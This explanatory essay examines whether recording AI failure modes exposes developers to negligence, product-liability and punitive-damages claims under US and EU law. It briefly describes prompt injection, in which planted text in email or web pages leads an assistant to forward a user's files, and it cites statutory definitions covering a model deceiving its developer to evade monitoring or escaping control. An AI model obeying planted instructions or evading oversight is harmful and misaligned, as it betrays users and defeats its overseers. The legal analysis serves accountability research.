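# Does documenting AI failure modes increase developers' liability and discourage transparency?

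## The documents AI developers write and the two questions they raise

AI developers test their models before and after release and record how they fail. They publish some of these records, send some to public authorities and keep the rest. A known failure mode is a way of failing that the developer has observed or recorded. Engineers, customers and regulators use such records to make systems safer, but a person harmed by a system may use them in court to show that the developer knew of the danger. If honest record-keeping increases their liability, developers have a reason to record and publish less. The relevant law is mostly American, much of it state law, though the European Union has its own rules.

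### What developers write

The simplest of the documents is the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018. It is a short text that explains what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card covers the whole product around the model, including its filters, data sources and the tools it can operate. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual contents into four parts: intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and limitations. The paper describes the limitations part, where a developer records known weaknesses, as perhaps the most useful for a business deciding whether to adopt the system.

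OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models. Meta has published 22 system cards for systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve a similar purpose, and Google relies mainly on model cards. Outside this group, the practice is inconsistent. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as uneven and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

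Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, covers prompt injection among other risks, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues note. A model that reads web pages or email for a user may come across text an attacker has planted, such as an order to forward the user's files, and follow that order as if it came from the user. A customer who loses money this way could sue, and the customer's lawyer could find that the developer had described the weakness in writing.

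Besides system cards, developers write other documents that the public often sees only in summary. A red-team report records tests in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. A risk report covers test results and safeguards and gives the developer's judgment of the remaining danger. An incident report describes harm or a near miss for the public or an authority.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper with several authors from Google DeepMind, lists information that developers could usefully report. The list includes the results of internal and external safety tests, incidents that caused death or serious injury, near misses, and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or the company did not adopt them. That last item would be very informative to both regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. Public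 collections are no substitute for such reports. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use and did not track near misses.

### What developers must write

For years the major developers published their safety policies voluntarily, as California's legislature acknowledged when it made part of the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin's briefing, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing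 operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A system card or model card is enough if it contains the required information. The basic information is routine, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and must separately publish a framework describing how they manage such risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from their internal use of their models.

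SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. An assistant that empties one customer's bank account after a prompt injection and a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous medical advice both fall far below that threshold. The statute encourages fuller disclosure but does not require developers to describe such everyday failures in a system card, so a cautious legal department could cut much of the card's section on limitations and still comply with SB 53.

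Incident reports have shorter deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

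New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its publication rules, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, follow California's almost word for word, and a system card again counts. Its reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and on November 17 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank study of the three states, reports that Illinois has enacted a similar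 law. Both California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

The European Union requires more documentation but less public disclosure. Its AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models with the widest reach. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to conduct and document adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming) and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It does not require them to publish the results, and confidentiality rules cover the information authorities obtain. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply.

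These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Answering such a request creates another dated record of what the company knew.

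### The legal vocabulary

Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Liability depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer would have anticipated that general kind of harm. The claimant does not have to show that the developer actually foresaw it.

Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. A product may be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unreasonably dangerous design or the lack of an adequate warning. American courts often judge designs and warnings by a test close to negligence, so foreseeability matters in those cases too.

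Lawyers also distinguish actual knowledge, what the developer knew, from constructive knowledge, what the law treats it as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Recklessness is worse than negligence and means going ahead despite a known or obvious serious risk that the developer could easily have reduced. Courts may then award punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the loss.

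Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. These can include email, chat messages and test logs that a company never meant outsiders to read. Some of them are exempt under privilege, a rule that protects certain communications such as legal advice.

### Finding, recording and publishing

People often use "documenting" a failure to mean finding a flaw, recording it and publishing it, but each of these acts changes a developer's legal position differently. Risk-management standards already partly separate them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the standards treat identifying a risk as one stage of the process, and recording and reporting as activities that accompany every stage.

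Suppose a tester finds that an email assistant obeys planted instructions. The company now has actual knowledge of the flaw, or something close to it, even if nobody writes the finding down, because the tester can be made to testify. The finding can also start a statutory deadline, such as California's, which is 15 days from the discovery of an incident. If the company never runs the test but any careful developer would have, a court may still treat the company as knowing what the test would have shown.

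When the tester writes down the result, it becomes much easier to prove what the company knew. A log records the date, how often the attack worked and who was told, so the proof doesn't depend on a witness's memory. The law requires some of these records. The EU requires documentation of adversarial tests, and a developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the unredacted information for five years.

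Publishing the result lets people with a possible claim cite it in a complaint before discovery begins, but it also tells users what to guard against. Withholding a recorded flaw protects a developer less than it seems to, because the record remains open to discovery and the developer gives up whatever protection a warning would have brought. A company that wants no evidence at all has to avoid recording flaws or avoid looking for them, and those are the worst options for safety.

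Kolt and colleagues saw the same danger in mandatory disclosure. They warned that a legal duty to disclose safety test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. They had no data on how often this happens, but a rule meant to make developers publish what they find could lead them to find fewer problems.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a record of a failure mode raises the developer's legal exposure, compared with having no record. The second is whether fear of that exposure makes developers less candid. The answers can differ. Lawyers may overestimate the danger and cut a system card that would have done no harm in court. Or the danger may be real and a company may publish anyway, because a statute requires it or large customers insist.

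The question about developers' behavior is the harder of the two to study from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A system card may be thin because lawyers trimmed it, because testers found little, or because testers had little time.

In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argued in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news outlet Axios, that candor is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less candor and call that the rational legal move. In their account, product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and punitive damages depend on whether a company knew the danger and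 released the product anyway.

This simplifies the law. A claimant can often win compensation without proving that the developer actually knew of the risk, and a company that knew of a risk and worked hard to reduce it is in a different position from one that ignored it. The forecast about lawyers is plausible, but the column gives no example of a lawyer weakening a document.

VandeHei and Allen also mix two kinds of evidence. They imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading a jury the public warnings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, and they expect internal memos to backfire similarly. A chief executive's remark that AI is dangerous may influence a jury's view of the company, but it is weak proof that a particular email assistant would obey a planted instruction, whereas a red-team log of that failure is strong proof. Engineers also need that log to fix the assistant,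 so the legal pressure falls on the records that matter most for safety.

The column also reports that defense lawyers will respond that the AI companies spoke often about dangers and worked hard to protect users and reduce harm. The claim about protection probably matters more, since warning often without fixing the problems is close to what the plaintiff alleges. To prove it made fixes, the company will need dated records of what it found and what it changed.

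## How a known failure mode affects negligence and product-defect claims

A person injured by an AI system will usually sue its developer for negligence, a product defect, or both. Neither claim normally requires proof that the developer knew of the flaw, but a record of it helps the claimant, mostly by making the case easier to prove. In one situation, where the developer investigated further than the law required, the record can allow a claim to succeed that would otherwise fail.

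Negligence has four parts: duty, breach, causation and injury. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not to be present, as Choi explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024).

### Duty and injury

American law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so bystanders can sue as well as customers. Defendants rarely contest the duty, and claimants seldom need a red-team log to establish it. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, sees a bigger obstacle in states whose courts examine foreseeability closely when deciding whether a duty exists, because a judge there can end a case before a jury hears about the developer's tests.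 The article proposes that those courts treat injuries caused by the malfunction or misuse of autonomous agents as a foreseeable general type of harm.

A recorded failure that never injures anyone gives rise to no negligence claim, and when someone is injured, the type of injury can matter more than anything in the developer's files. If a prompt injection makes the email assistant empty a customer's bank account, the customer has lost money but suffered no physical injury or property damage. Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic loss and leave such disputes to contract law. A detailed log of the flaw wouldn't change that. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same gap where a chatbot causes a child severe emotional distress, and argues that courts should extend the duty of care to behavior that would be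 a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. For now, the records that matter most in negligence concern failures that can injure people or damage property, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a drug.

### What the developer should have known

The standard for breach is objective. Courts would expect anyone who builds models, from an unpaid hobbyist to a paid expert, to know what a reasonably careful model builder knows. Choi writes that ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no excuse. Courts would not expect developers to apply cutting-edge research that is not yet established practice.

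Constructive knowledge follows from this standard. Ramakrishnan cites an example from drug law, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that it is too harmful for anyone to use.

Because only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, the two sides will describe the same accident differently. Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and turns on the stove while the resident sleeps, setting fire to something nearby. The developer will describe the exact chain of events and argue that nobody could have predicted it. The resident will answer that an agent that controls a stove can obviously start a fire. Most scholars who have written on this point side with the resident, and Choi writes that the precise manner of injury doesn't matter if the developer should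 have foreseen its general nature.

A log can therefore be used against a developer even if it doesn't include the specific failure that caused the accident. Test results showing that the agent sometimes switched on the wrong appliance would support the resident's case, even though no tester tried the stove. For the same reason, a developer gains little by describing failures narrowly.

Public knowledge is sometimes enough to show that a developer could have foreseen a failure. Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs containing court decisions that a chatbot invented, so any developer can foresee that its model may fabricate sources. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) go further in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, arguing that fabrication begins at a calculable point inside the model, which makes it a foreseeable engineering risk. Their calculation represents a whole language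 model by one simplified component and three-number vectors, so it is weak evidence about any commercial product. A claimant could rely on the publicized incidents instead.

Judges may differ on what counts as foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the think tank RAND, point out that a developer may benefit when a risk is new and has never caused harm. But developers may not often argue that a harm was unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI company, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behavior, argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, so the case centers on their testing and how they responded to the results.

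### Weighing the cost of a fix

How much precaution is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L:

B < P × L

Jurors don't usually see this formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Lawyers and economists use the formula to make the comparison explicit.

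Suppose a developer plans to offer a medical chatbot for one year. The chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses. A fix would cost $2 million, and each injury would cost $5 million. The developer expects 0.1 injuries over the year, so using the expected number of injuries for P, the expected loss is $0.5 million. The fix costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the developer may reasonably leave it out. Then a red-team test shows that one injury a year is likely. The expected loss rises to $5 million, and the developer is negligent if it still declines to make the fix.

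Now suppose the developer never ran the test, which would have cost $100,000. The formula applies to the test too. Say the original estimate of 0.1 injuries reflected a 10% chance that the flaw would cause one injury a year and a 90% chance that it was harmless. Without the test, the expected loss is $0.5 million. With it, the developer spends $100,000 on the test and has a 10% chance of needing the $2 million fix, so the expected cost is $0.3 million if the fix prevents all injuries. A reasonable developer would therefore have run the test, discovered the flaw and fixed it, spending $2.1 million to prevent a $5 million loss. The developer that skipped the test is liable for the same injury as the one that ran it and ignored the result.

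The result changes if only an unusual $4 million research project could have revealed the flaw. The project would cost far more than the $0.5 million of harm the developer expected, so skipping it would not be negligent. But courts also consider special knowledge that a defendant actually has. If the developer runs the project anyway and finds the flaw, it must then spend the $2 million or be liable for the injury. The investigation therefore creates a liability the developer would not otherwise have had. The most advanced safety research on new models often goes beyond established practice, so this exception matters more in AI than in industries with settled tests.

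Testing can also help a developer in court. In the example, nine out of ten tests would find no serious flaw. If a user later suffered an injury that the test could not have predicted, the log would be good evidence that the developer had been careful.

### Connecting the breach to the injury

A claimant who proves that a developer was careless must still show that the carelessness, and not just the model, caused the injury. If the developer failed to test for a flaw, the claimant has to show that a test would have revealed it and that the developer would then have fixed it or held back the model. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks the opacity of AI models will make this very hard. Partly for that reason, he favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful.

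A record of the flaw removes most of this difficulty. The claimant no longer has to show what a test would have found, because the developer ran the test, saw the failure and released the model anyway. This is probably the largest practical difference between a documented flaw and one the developer should have found.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts often relax the rules on causation when strict proof would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In failure-to-warn cases, for example, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed an adequate warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, allowing a jury to infer causation when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happens. Judges also require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is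 strong. A log that clearly shows carelessness may therefore help a claimant succeed despite a weakness elsewhere in the case.

The question is more complicated when an attacker exploits the flaw. Many courts hold that another person's wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect AI companies' own acknowledgments of misuse to count as evidence that it was foreseeable. For example, a developer whose system card describes prompt injection would find it difficult to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability would be bad policy, and they could do the same for AI developers. Victims may also never bring a claim, because a person whose bank password is stolen may not find out that the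 thief used an AI system, let alone which one.

### Industry custom and a company's own rules

Courts look to common practice when they decide what care is reasonable. According to the RAND report, if most companies in an industry take a precaution, courts will usually treat a company's failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. The report suggests that developers consider testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring for misuse and securing the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Each company that adopts and publicizes these precautions makes it legally riskier for its competitors to omit them.

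Following industry custom is not a complete defense. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework's supplement on generative AI recommends a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk, and the paper argues that a developer without such a plan is already breaching its duty.

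A voluntary standard is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may decide that the developer met its duty in some other way. The claimant must also prove that a plan would have prevented the injury. Common practice may be hard to establish when companies' habits differ so much. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, says that lawyers have long struggled to build negligence claims about software because it is hard to say what the standard of care is.

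A company's own safety policy can help fill this gap. Ramakrishnan notes that courts in car cases already consider manufacturers' policies and release decisions. If an AI developer's policy requires two weeks of red-teaming before release and the developer allows two days, a claimant can argue that the company's own experts thought two days too few. But the policy doesn't set the legal standard, because a company may adopt a stricter rule than the law requires, and breaking that rule isn't automatically negligent. A jury may not keep this distinction in mind, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to specific ones. SB 53's framework requirement limits that option for large developers.

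### Design defects and the duty to test

A claimant can also argue that the AI system is a defective product, though courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. A California trial court concluded in 2023 that social media platforms were not, but let negligence claims against them continue.

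Where product law applies, many states judge a design by a risk-utility test, which weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. California's standard jury instruction requires the claimant to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

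A red-team report bears on almost all of these points. It may show how often the failure occurred, and the engineers' notes on possible fixes may show that a safer design was available and inexpensive. In California the developer also needs such records, because it has the burden of justifying its design. In many other states the burden stays on the claimant, who must usually identify a reasonable alternative design. The developer's notes may be the best place to find one.

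Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. What the developer knew has little bearing on the result.

Developers may raise a state-of-the-art defense, which varies in its details by state. The basic argument is that nobody could have discovered the risk, or built a safer design, with the knowledge and technology available at the time. A dated record of the flaw defeats the claim that the risk was undiscoverable. But it may support the claim that a safer design could not have been built, if it shows that engineers tried several fixes and that each failed or made the model much less useful.

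A manufacturer must test its product as carefully as the danger warrants, and the law holds it to the knowledge of an expert in its field. Many courts ask whether a failure to test led to a defective design, a missing warning or a careless release, rather than treating it as a separate claim. This approach is awkward for AI because a developer chooses some of a model's features, such as its standing instructions, but most of its behavior emerges from training. Ramakrishnan argues that when a model has a hidden dangerous tendency that more testing would have exposed, asking a jury about "an alternative design" will only confuse it. In his view, the complaint is really about the testing, which a negligence claim addresses directly. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, argues that claimants in product cases can also point to testing and the choice of training data.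 Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on the finished product will make jurors give such decisions the wrong weight.

Product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. It would not apply to a model stolen from a developer's servers or one that injures someone while the company is using it internally. Negligence can cover both, so internal test reports remain relevant even for models that no customer has used.

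### Flaws found after release

Many states require a manufacturer to warn of dangers it discovers after a sale, if a reasonable company would do so. Courts consider how serious the danger is, whether the company can identify and reach the product's users, and whether those users are likely to know of the danger already. A maker of kitchen appliances may find it too expensive to trace buyers years later.

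The developer of a hosted chatbot deals with its users every day and can display a notice, change the model or withdraw it. *Lance v. Wyeth* describes a company's duty as ranging from a warning to a stronger warning to taking the product off the market. The duty applies to companies that continue selling a product as well as to those introducing one. A hosted developer therefore has little justification for doing nothing after a post-release test finds a serious flaw. A developer that lets people download its model has fewer options, since it may not know who has a copy and cannot force anyone to update it. A good warning can also protect the developer from liability.

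### Does documentation lower a developer's costs?

Under a negligence standard, a developer benefits from keeping good records because proof of care can defeat the claim. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for the models behind today's chatbots and agents. In one of his examples, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion in damage, and the developer has only $5 billion in assets. Spending $10 million on safety leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, $50 million leaves 0.5%, and $200 million leaves 0.1%.

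Under strict liability, the developer does best with the cheapest option. It spends $10 million and faces a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion, for an expected total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the middle option. Under negligence, the middle option costs only $50 million if a court accepts it as reasonable care, because the developer then owes nothing. This incentive does not extend to the $200 million option. The Hand formula would require that option, since the last $150 million prevents $800 million in expected damage, but it costs the developer more than it could save by escaping liability.

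Ramakrishnan would also let a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide, reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either rule would make missing records riskier for developers, because they would need logs to defend themselves against a claim that could proceed without them.

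Choi also favors negligence, because it focuses on the people who build and test models rather than on the technology. He suggests that courts might treat AI developers like doctors and judge them by the customs of their profession, at least while methods are changing quickly. Experts would then have to describe those customs in court, which would make some of them public. But an industry that tests and documents little would set its own low standard, the outcome the court rejected in the tugboat case.

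Kierans and colleagues make the most optimistic claim, that better documentation can both increase safety and reduce developers' costs. Their evidence comes from other industries and doesn't compare legal bills, settlements or insurance premiums between companies that kept thorough records and similar companies that didn't. The analogies are also weaker than they look. A federal statute caps American nuclear operators' liability for accidents, regardless of how good their records are. Aviation authorities require detailed software records, so there are no manufacturers without them to compare, and Kierans and colleagues concede that the requirements may raise development costs. Their healthcare example shows that poor information makes it hard to tell whether a doctor or an AI system caused an injury. Better records would help settle that, but they would sometimes show that the developer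 was at fault. The strongest support is a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that well-documented governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. However, much of that benefit may come from the good governance rather than its documentation.

The medical chatbot example allows a rough check of the claim that documentation saves money. Testing for the flaw, and fixing it if it proves serious, costs the developer an average of $300,000. If the developer skips the test, its expected damages are $500,000 multiplied by the chance that an injured user sues and wins. Skipping the test is cheaper if that chance is below 60%, even though the law required the test. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost customers and punitive damages, any of which could change the answer. A developer that would fix whatever it found has good reason to keep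 records, because they help prove it took care and add little cost. But if a developer would leave the flaw in place, the same records raise the user's chance of winning, so documentation doesn't save it money.

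## Recklessness and punitive damages, where actual knowledge counts

In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person receives the same compensation whether the developer knew of the flaw or should have known. Punitive damages depend far more on what the developer actually knew, and they can be much larger than the compensation. In a 1970s case about a car fire, a jury awarded one victim about $2.5 million for his injuries and $125 million to punish the manufacturer.

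### What counts as reckless

A widely used definition of recklessness comes from section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts may choose to follow. It was written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The definition requires that the defendant know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same position. Taking a precaution against the risk must also be so small a burden, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

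The requirement about precautions resembles the Hand formula but requires a much wider gap between the cost of the precaution and the expected loss, though the Restatement sets no fixed ratio. In the medical chatbot example, the $2 million fix costs 40% of the $5 million expected loss. Refusing it is negligent, but a court might not call the burden slight. If a $20,000 filter would prevent the same injury, it would cost 0.4% of the expected loss, and a jury could easily conclude that a developer who refused it didn't care.

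Many states allow punitive damages for reckless conduct. Recklessness can also cost a developer other protections, since some proposed safe harbors exclude it.

### California's test for punitive damages

The rule is stricter in California, home to several of the largest AI companies. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code allows punitive damages only if the claimant proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence. That is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" standard that applies to the rest of an injury claim.

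A defendant can act with malice without wishing to hurt anyone. The current definition, which the Santa Barbara Superior Court quoted in a housing case, includes "despicable conduct" carried on with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the car-fire case, the California Court of Appeal explained that conscious disregard means the defendant was aware of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. Ford had objected that a safer design is almost always possible, so a rule based on "possible" injuries would condemn nearly every design decision. The court agreed that the test should refer to probable injury.

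A claimant who sues a company must also connect the malice to its leadership. Under the Civil Code's rule for corporate employers, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or approved the misconduct. To identify managing agents, the court in *Grimshaw* looked for people with discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. A job title doesn't settle the question. The claimant also needs clear and convincing evidence of this connection to leadership, according to a 2003 decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, a standard jury instruction with notes. These requirements still applied in November 2026, according to the California law firm Shouse Law.

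### What a red-team report can prove

A red-team report is strongest as proof of awareness, because it shows that on a certain date the company's testers saw the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. Jurors give such proof great weight. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) recounts that after a case about fuel tanks on General Motors trucks, jurors who spoke to a reporter kept repeating that "they knew".

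The report may also show that injury was probable, depending on how the testers worked. Forty dangerous answers in 1,000 realistic conversations would be good evidence of that. One dangerous answer after an expert spent a week trying to provoke it would show only that the failure was possible. Because red-teamers try to make a model fail, they will often find a higher failure rate than ordinary users experience, and the developer's lawyers will point this out.

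If the testers recommended a filter, estimated its price and showed that it worked, their report gives the claimant much of the case for recklessness. A list of failures alone does not show whether a precaution was cheap.

The report usually can't prove that the company's leaders were responsible, because testers seldom set company policy. The claimant will need a distribution list, the slides from a release meeting, a signed approval or a witness. A report written before the company responded also can't show what the response was. If the file contains no later documents, a jury may infer that nobody acted, but that inference may not meet the clear and convincing evidence standard.

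VandeHei and Allen's account of punitive damages is therefore too broad for California, where a claimant must prove disregard as well as knowledge.

### The documents in the Ford Pinto case

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car struck it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The impact punctured the fuel tank, and the car filled with flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body.

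In Ford's crash tests, prototypes and a production car leaked fuel in rear impacts at about 21 miles per hour. Vehicles modified with a rubber bladder inside the tank, a stronger rear structure or the tank above the axle passed. Individual fixes cost between $1.80 and about $10 a car. The results reached the vice presidents who approved production. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its log recorded a dangerous failure and a cheap fix that worked, and its executives released the model without the fix.

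Exhibit 125, the internal cost document in the appeals court's opinion, is a report that Ford's engineers presented in April 1971. One vice president chaired the meeting and another attended. The report estimated what a proposed federal fuel-leak standard would cost the company across its car lines. The engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add a bladder or a protective "flak suit" to the affected cars, at $4 to $8 per car. The opinion puts the saving from waiting at $20.9 million, although a passage it quotes from the report gives $10.9 million for 1974 and 1975.

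The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had rightly admitted the report, exhibit 125. A jury could reasonably infer from it that managers knew of an inexpensive way to make the tank safe and delayed it to save money. The report therefore provided the price of the precaution and a link to senior management, which a bare test result usually lacks. The court described Ford as balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but the passages it quotes from the report put no value on a life. They also include the engineers' view that, given newer crash tests, moving the tank was probably unnecessary, which could have helped Ford.

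The famous Pinto memo is a different document, a study that compared $137.5 million in costs with $49.6 million in benefits and valued each burn death at $200,000. Drawing on it, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told the public that Ford had put a dollar value on human life and concluded that safety improvements weren't profitable. But Viscusi explains that the study concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in anticipation of a federal rule. At $11 a vehicle, the total cost implies 12.5 million vehicles, about six times the number of Pintos then on the road. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the study covered American cars in general.

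Viscusi writes that lawyers nevertheless used the rollover study in court to portray Ford as callous. In explaining why the evidence showed malice, the appeals court relied instead on the crash tests, the managers' knowledge of them and the decision to delay the fixes. It also relied on testimony from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-test program. Copp said that top management knew the tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money.

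The trial judge cut the punitive award from $125 million to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the lower figure. The appeals court also refused to require clear and convincing evidence of malice. The legislature later added that requirement and the word "despicable" to the statute, so a claimant with the same documents would face a harder test today.

Ford's defenders point out that the Pinto was not unusually dangerous overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz's research, gives an annual rate of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. But in a separate Ford analysis of deaths in rear-end fires, the Pinto's rate was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. A good average safety record doesn't rebut evidence that managers knew of a particular weakness and declined a cheap fix. An AI developer that cited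 its model's overall safety scores would have the same problem.

### How mock jurors punished a cost analysis

Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) reports an experiment that tested whether jurors punish companies for analyzing risk. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about fatal car accidents caused by an electrical system. In the main scenarios, the manufacturer had not made a design change that would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants received standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award them and how much.

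The versions differed in how the company had made its decision. Viscusi's follow-up study of 206 people added a version in which the company ignored its own analysis and another in which it explained why such analyses are useful.

| Company's conduct | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
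| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: a staff engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: analysis with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

Jurors punished the company more severely when it placed a higher value on lives. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's own figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. Yet by the government's method, the company was right not to make the change, which would have cost $4 million for each life saved, more than the regulator's value of $3 million per life.

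The table's top row shows that 85% of participants wanted to punish the company even when it had done no analysis. Writing an analysis increased the size of the award much more than the chance of one. Consistent with this, the published article's abstract reports that sound analyses did not reduce the likelihood of punitive damages. The discussion paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that analyses increased the frequency of awards.

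The experiment is a limited guide to real trials because participants read short descriptions and answered individually, without hearing witnesses or debating the case. They also knew that a court had already ordered compensation, which may have suggested that the company deserved blame. Deliberation might not have softened the results, however. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a 2002 book that Viscusi co-wrote, reports that group deliberation made awards larger and more variable in the book's experiments.

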